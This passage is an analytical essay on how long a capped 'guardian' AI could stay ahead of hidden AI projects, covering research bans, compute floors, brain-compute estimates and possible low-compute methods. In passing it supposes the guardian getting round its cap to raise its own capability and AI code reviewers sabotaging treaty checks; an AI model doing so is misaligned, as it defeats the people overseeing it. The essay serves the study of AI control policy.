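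How much this would shorten a guardian's lead depends on whether AI systems can keep finding better methods without more chips. Eth and Davidson (2025) argue in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* that this is plausible. They expect that soon after AI systems can replace any remote researcher at a leading AI company, a company will be able to run many times more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better software would make those systems better at research, and they would then produce still better software.

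Diminishing returns work against this cycle, because researchers find the easiest improvements first. The balance depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In a simple version of the model, AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of chips, and their output rises in proportion to their efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before.

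If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the last, and if r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the last. A thousandfold lead is about ten doublings. If the first takes 7.6 months, as it would if g were 3, the lead lasts 2.1 years when r is 2, 6.3 years when r is 1, and more than 600 years when r is 0.5.

Eth and Davidson compared the speed of past software progress with the growth in the number of researchers and concluded that r is probably above 1. But researchers' computing power also grew quickly in those years. If some of the progress came from bigger experiments rather than more people, r is lower than the comparison suggests. The rising compute behind each innovation in Barnett's list is some evidence that bigger experiments did contribute.

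They accept that a fixed number of chips would limit how many experiments can run at once, and that each new generation of AI could take months to train. But they argue that better algorithms have made experiments and training runs more efficient, so both could keep getting faster. Scher notes that researchers still disagree about how serious the shortage of compute would be.

A shortage of chips would limit a small hidden project most, because every chip that runs an automated researcher is unavailable for experiments. Eth and Davidson were considering leading companies, which have enough chips for both. The greater danger to a guardian may be a large company or government that already has the chips and uses permitted AI systems to do forbidden research.

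#### What a guardian could watch

Inspectors could respond by controlling what AI systems do. Scher suggests allowing monitored chips to run only approved models, and keeping those models poor at AI research, for instance by limiting code to 5 per cent of their training data. This would make them worse at programming, one of the main things people use AI for. Nobody can yet prove that a model lacks an ability, so a model could pass the tests and still be good at AI research.

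None of this would affect models that people have already downloaded. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett thinks it could be impossible to verify that every copy of a dangerous model is gone. A research ban would therefore work best if it began before AI systems could do the research alone.

A guardian could watch far more than human inspectors can. It could read all the code on every monitored chip, follow experiments as they ran and talk to thousands of researchers in a day. That would make work on declared chips very hard to hide, but it would help less against a project using chips the guardian has not found.

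A guardian that polices research must understand it well enough to recognise a new training method in somebody's code and judge what the method would do. Over time, it would collect the world's most complete record of efficient methods. A thief who stole that record could cut R for a hidden project in one step. The guardian could also use the methods to raise its own capability, if it wanted to and could get round its cap. Scher similarly worries that people might trick AI systems that review code for a treaty, or that the systems might sabotage the checks.

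### Lost benefits and surveillance of science

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would mean giving up beneficial uses of AI, end the American lead in AI, and impose costs on industry and financial markets. The losses would grow with time. *The Price of Progress* finds that better algorithms cut the cost of running AI at a given level of performance about threefold a year. If that rate would otherwise have continued, running the same AI after five years of a complete ban would cost about 240 times as much as it would have without the ban. A guardian under such a ban would also be unable to run more copies of itself on the same chips, unless it kept doing the research in private.

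Their main reply is that the alternative is worse. They argue that even a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and that societies take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. If the danger is that large, a ban that works is worth slower progress in AI. The argument is weaker for a ban that only partly works, since people would give up nearly as much for less protection. It is also weaker once a guardian exists, because the ban then helps only against risk that the guardian's other measures would miss.

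Enforcement would change how scientists work. The methods Scher lists include monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces that ban personal devices, official review of papers before publication, and lie detectors. American intelligence agencies use lie detectors on their staff, although scientists have not shown that the tests screen people reliably. Scher warns that governments could use some of these methods for political repression or to suppress legitimate research, and that even well-meaning officials could damage work the ban was not meant to cover.

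Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict some nuclear research. Scher and colleagues suggest that shared international control, narrowly defined powers and openness about how officials use them would reduce the danger from their treaty.

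This defence does not easily apply to a guardian. The treaty prevents a concentration of power by preventing superintelligence, but whoever directs a guardian already controls the strongest AI in the world. A research ban would give them a reason to read scientists' private work as well. The proposed safeguards would still help, especially if no single government could direct the guardian.

### Where AI research ends

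Scher and colleagues hope for a ban that does negligible damage outside AI, even if it has to be fairly broad within the field. The oldest entry in Barnett's list, a 2014 technique for dividing work among groups of threads on a graphics chip, shows how hard that would be. Its inventors developed it to simulate the chemistry of combustion, and DeepSeek used it ten years later to train a language model. Another entry, the usual method of splitting text into tokens, began in 1994 as a way to compress files.

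No official could have foreseen those uses. A ban meant to catch such ideas in advance would have to cover much of the research on compilers, data compression, optimisation and numerical mathematics. A faster way to multiply large grids of numbers would help engineers and physicists, but also make almost every AI model cheaper to train. Scher accepts that predicting where research will lead is inherently difficult, and leaves open what a treaty should prohibit.

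The ban could leave general ideas alone and restrict only attempts to apply them to general-purpose AI. Mathematicians and chip programmers could then work freely, and an inspector would step in when somebody tested their results on a language model. This would be much fairer to other fields. But many such tests can run on eight H100s, and a hidden project could take ideas from the open literature and test them itself.

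### The effect on safety research

A ban that stopped safety research would waste the time a guardian provides, but some of that research also makes AI more efficient. Researchers who wanted AI to follow human intentions did much to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training favours the better ones. OpenAI reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

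Much safety work could continue under a ban. Researchers could study existing models, test them for dangerous behaviour and try to understand how they work inside. A new way of training models to be honest would be harder to permit, because MIRI's treaty allows medium-sized training runs to use only approved methods. Officials could class such work as controlled research and supervise it, but they would have to decide whether each method mainly made models safer or more capable, and some would do both.

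Some critics of a long halt think AI systems could soon do the safety research themselves, so a short pause would be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that early systems may be unable to solve the problem, and that people may be unable to trust or control them. More capable systems would be more likely to succeed but more dangerous to build. This is a good reason not to rely entirely on automated safety research, but a guardian's operators could still use the systems they already have.

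A research ban that was too broad could also prolong itself by slowing safety research. If the ban was meant to last until safety researchers had a long record of success, as MIRI's treaty suggests, the guardian would have to keep it in place longer, which would give hidden projects more time to find a better method.

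## Whether compute requirements have a floor, and what a new method would do

A research ban would be unnecessary if efficiency stopped improving while the guardian was still ahead. The floor in the cap lifetime formula is the least compute that any method could use. If a hidden project can never gather that much, the cap holds indefinitely. Otherwise, the cap eventually fails, and the pace of research affects only when that happens.

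Suppose the guardian took 10²⁷ FLOP to train and the floor is 10²⁵. Once methods reached that floor, a project with 1,000 hidden H100s could match the guardian with less than a year of training. A project with 100 would need about eight years, which would give the guardian a long time to notice it.

### The limits of current methods

Some improvements have hard ceilings. No chip can run at more than full capacity, and no number can take up less than one bit, as Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose a hidden project runs its chips at 40 per cent of their peak speed and uses 16-bit numbers. Running the chips at full speed would make it 2.5 times as fast. If speed rose in proportion as the numbers shrank, one-bit numbers would make it 16 times as fast again, though they would probably also make the model worse. Together these two improvements could multiply B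 by at most 40, which would shorten a guardian's lead by 3.4 years at a g of 3.

Corrections such as the 2022 change to the balance between model size and the amount of training text also improve efficiency only once.

Newer model designs may also be close to a limit. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) lists several, including Mamba and xLSTM, that match the transformer but do not substantially beat it. The commenter concludes that these designs share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Another reader replies that the bottleneck could come from the general approach behind all of them, which would leave room for a different approach.

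The NanoGPT contest shows diminishing returns. A commenter on Byrnes's analysis of algorithmic progress plotted training time against the number of records set. Until about the twelfth record, the time halved each time the total number of records grew 2.4-fold. After that, each halving took a 3.7-fold increase. But the later curve has no floor and keeps falling as long as people keep finding improvements, though each halving takes longer.

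Byrnes describes an old disagreement about how much such methods can be improved. One school, which he associates with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, holds that people get close to a method's limit soon after they have the hardware and data for it. In 2018, Christiano guessed that 20 good graduate students from 1990, given the computers, data and software tools of 2017, could nearly match that year's best results in about three years. The other school expects thousands of person-years of small discoveries to add up to enormous savings.

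Byrnes mostly sides with the first school, but makes an exception for methods that work in a completely different way. That exception should worry a guardian's designers, because a floor on the compute one method needs does not apply to every method. The transformer, published in 2017, needed far less compute than any LSTM to reach the same results at large scale. Someone refining LSTMs a year earlier might have seen the gains shrink and concluded that the limit was near.

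### The brain as evidence of a lower floor

The human brain works differently from today's models and, as Scher and colleagues noted, learns from far less data. A child of 12 has heard perhaps 100 million words, while a leading language model trains on tens of trillions. But learning from less data can take more computation. Programs that master a video game after two hours of play do so by replaying and simulating those hours many times.

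A better comparison counts the brain's computation directly. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Joseph Carlsmith estimated how many operations a second a computer would need to perform any mental task the brain can. His shorter *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) sets out the main calculation. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 operations per signal, this comes to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second.

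Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software. A person reaches the age of 32 after about 10⁹ seconds, so a rough figure for all the computation behind an adult's abilities is:

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP

Carlsmith estimates the computation needed to run a system as capable as the brain, and he warns that training an AI takes far more than using it once. The multiplication is still reasonable for a brain, because a brain learns while it runs and his estimate allows for the operations involved in learning.

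The table repeats the calculation for other values. The last column assumes that the chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Operations a second | Carlsmith's judgement | Total over 10⁹ seconds (FLOP) | H100s needed to perform it in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | Low end of the plausible range | 10²² | 1 |
| 10¹⁵ | More likely than not to be enough | 10²⁴ | 80 |
| 10¹⁷ | High end of the plausible range | 10²⁶ | 8,000 |
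| 10²¹ | Less than a 10 per cent chance that more is necessary | 10³⁰ | 80 million |

The answer therefore ranges from a single chip to far more chips than anyone could hide. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. One detailed model of how a neuron behaves suggests that the whole brain might need about 10²¹ operations a second. But neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's work, so a computer might not have to imitate every one. The brain also had to fit into a skull and run on very little energy, and it evolved without ever being redesigned from scratch. Carlsmith finds the arguments for lower numbers more convincing.

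Even if the brain's compute were known exactly, a human-level system might need less. Carlsmith compares this to planning a bridge when only one such bridge exists. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might use fewer. The floor might also be higher for a guardian well above human level than for a human-level system, and we can't infer from the brain how much higher.

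Memory could be a tighter limit than arithmetic. If a brain-like system needed one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, it would fill the memory of about 1,250 H100s, even though 80 of them could do the arithmetic in a year. Concealing 1,250 chips would be much harder than concealing 80. How much memory a computer would need is as uncertain as the number of operations.

#### What evolution contributed

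The figure of 10²⁴ FLOP leaves out the work evolution did to give a child's brain its structure, drives and way of learning.

Ajeya Cotra, then a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated evolution's total computation in a 2020 draft report that Epoch AI has summarised. She assumed that about 10²¹ animals had been alive at any given time since the first neurons appeared, each computing about as much as a nematode worm. The total came to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. In estimating how much computation transformative AI would need with 2020 methods, she gave this figure a weight of 10 per cent and a human lifetime's computation 5 per cent.

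Her figure for a lifetime was about 10²⁸ FLOP, ten thousand times the simple product above. She went that high partly because machines are usually less efficient than their natural equivalents, and partly because somebody would probably have built such an AI already if a lifetime's computation were enough.

The floor covers only the final training run, so it also matters to a guardian whether a hidden project would have to repeat evolution's search. If anybody works out what evolution built into the brain, the project could use the answer without repeating the search. The answer may be compact, because the human genome holds less than a gigabyte and only part of it concerns the brain. If nobody works it out, the project would have to search for a substitute by computer, and could need anywhere from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

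### Why theory offers no guarantee

Mathematicians have proved lower limits on the computation that some simple tasks need. For example, any method that sorts n items by comparing them in pairs needs at least roughly n × log₂ n comparisons in the worst case. Nobody has proved a useful limit of this kind for learning general abilities. A proof would have to define those abilities exactly and show that no method, known or unknown, could learn them with less computation than the limit.

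Computer scientists often assume limits they can't prove, and a widely shared assumption can be wrong. The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether n true-or-false variables can be set to satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition involves three of the variables. Trying every combination takes up to 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that even the best method needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with n, and researchers relied on it to argue that many other problems are hard.

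*The Exponential Time Refutation* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof, and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic also published a refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), based on an algorithm that one of its models found without human help.

The refutation is a reason to distrust a compute floor that rests on expert opinion, especially since the opinion about 3-SAT had much more theory behind it than any estimate of how much compute a guardian's rival would need. It does not by itself show that training AI will take less compute. Developers do not train models by solving 3-SAT, and a method that is faster for extremely large n may save nothing at practical sizes.

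### Byrnes's case for a low-compute method

Byrnes expects somebody to find a method that needs far less compute than today's. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that the brain has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, which he thinks all use more or less the same learning method. The design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome. It changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet people used this one design to invent farming, science and rockets.

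Byrnes guesses that a method based on the same principles could reach human level from scratch with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the new method would need about 2 × 10²² FLOP. He thinks a single gaming chip could do it slowly, but expects researchers to use something like ten H100s for a couple of weeks. Tens of thousands of people or groups around the world could then train a superintelligence. His guess depends on his views about what the brain computes, which he does not defend in the essay.

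He also expects little warning. He thinks that once such a system did anything impressive, turning it into a superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research and two calendar years. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing, but a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Until it was nearly finished, it would look like a minor research project that language models easily outperformed.

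Byrnes explains why nobody has found the method yet by comparing it to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove despite a million-dollar prize. Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic has since proved it with Claude, the company's language model. The proof shows that a problem can be solved after more than a century of failed attempts. But it also counts against Byrnes's expectation that language models would remain research aids comparable to search engines. If they can do this kind of work, they may be able to find the low-compute method themselves, which he thought unlikely.

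### Whether weaker versions would come first

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied to Byrnes in the comments that he expects weaker and more expensive versions of any new method to come first. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody would use a much larger cluster to train a system that could do a large part of AI research. Developers could also combine the new method with language models or have it imitate people, which would bring useful results earlier and spread the gains over a longer period.

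Greenblatt disputes the lesson Byrnes draws from game-playing programs. He estimates that an AI like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times more compute to go from a skilled human's level to far beyond the best humans. A hidden project that had to gain that much through better methods alone would need three to five years at a g of 3. He adds that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, but people still took many years to develop it.

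Another commenter argued that because evolution improves brains through small changes, each part of the design must have been useful when it appeared, so a partial copy should work to some extent. A third reader objected that people copying a modern steam engine piece by piece might find that nothing worked until they added the last piece. Byrnes accepts that early versions would do something, but he thinks few people would notice them because they would do nothing that language models can't.

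AI progress appears to have been gradual so far. Cotra's forecast assumed that AI would improve smoothly with more compute and better algorithms, and Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a new kind of method would make such calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* concludes in 2026 that no such shift has happened. It finds only two breaks in the trends, one around 2010, when the growth rate of training runs changed, and one around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Cotra's forecast was still about 20 years too late, mainly because she assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30 per cent a year, when they improved about threefold a year. A guardian's designers could also misjudge the pace of progress, even if the trend is smooth.

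Greenblatt gives about a 3 per cent chance that a team with fewer than 32 H100s goes from an unimpressive system to a superintelligence in under two weeks. He gives a 10 per cent chance of a smaller jump, a sudden gain equivalent to about 400 times as much compute, before AI can fully automate AI research. Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree more about how likely and how fast such a jump would be than about whether a new method could produce one.

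### What a sudden jump would do to a guardian

A 400-fold efficiency gain would cut a thousandfold lead to 2.5-fold. If efficiency then tripled each year (g = 3), a hidden project with a fixed stock of chips would catch up in about ten months. If Byrnes is right, R would fall about 50,000-fold for a guardian trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. Sixteen hidden H100s could then match a human-level guardian after about five weeks of training.

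Operators couldn't predict either event from the trend. Their estimates of g from earlier models would stay steady until the new method appeared, because those models all used older methods. MIRI makes a similar point about scaling laws, the curves that relate a model's compute to its performance. These curves apply only while algorithms and data quality stay the same, so they can't be used to predict how much compute a superintelligence would need once those change.

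Greenblatt's reassurance is also weaker in a world with a guardian. His 3 per cent figure applies only if other groups are not deliberately holding back for a long period, for instance because of government rules, and a guardian would impose such a period. With no large clusters available for training new systems, nobody would openly build the compute-heavy early versions that he expects to come first, so a small hidden project might be the first to discover that the method worked. The same restrictions would probably delay the discovery, since fewer people would be looking for it, with fewer chips.

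The longer a cap lasts, the more time people have to find a new method. Byrnes guessed in 2025 that one would arrive in 5 to 25 years. If it is certain to arrive and equally likely to do so at any time in that window, a guardian whose cap took effect at the start of 2027, with a lead that would otherwise last 6.3 years, would have about a one in seven chance of losing that lead early to the new method. If a floor on the compute that current methods need stretched the lead to 20 years, the chance would be about four in five. These chances are lower if the method might not exist, but the risk still grows with every year that the cap is supposed to last.

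Byrnes's method would defeat limits on compute as well as the cap, because the 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty leaves unmonitored would be more than enough for it. Authorities could lower the limits as soon as they learned of the method, but they would have to make reductions in weeks that were meant to take years, and the limits would quickly reach the level of ordinary computers. A moving cap would help only if the guardian's operators learned of the method in time and were willing to risk using it, since they would be replacing a system they had studied for years with one that worked on different principles.

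A guardian could try to stop the research earlier, while it still involved small experiments. Byrnes thinks governments are so unlikely to regulate people who "play with toy models" and publish the results that the idea isn't worth discussing. He also worries that campaigns against large language models help the researchers trying to replace them, who can present their work as a safer alternative. A guardian that restricted only language models would have the same effect, because it would give AI researchers a reason to move into the fields where a low-compute method is most likely to appear.
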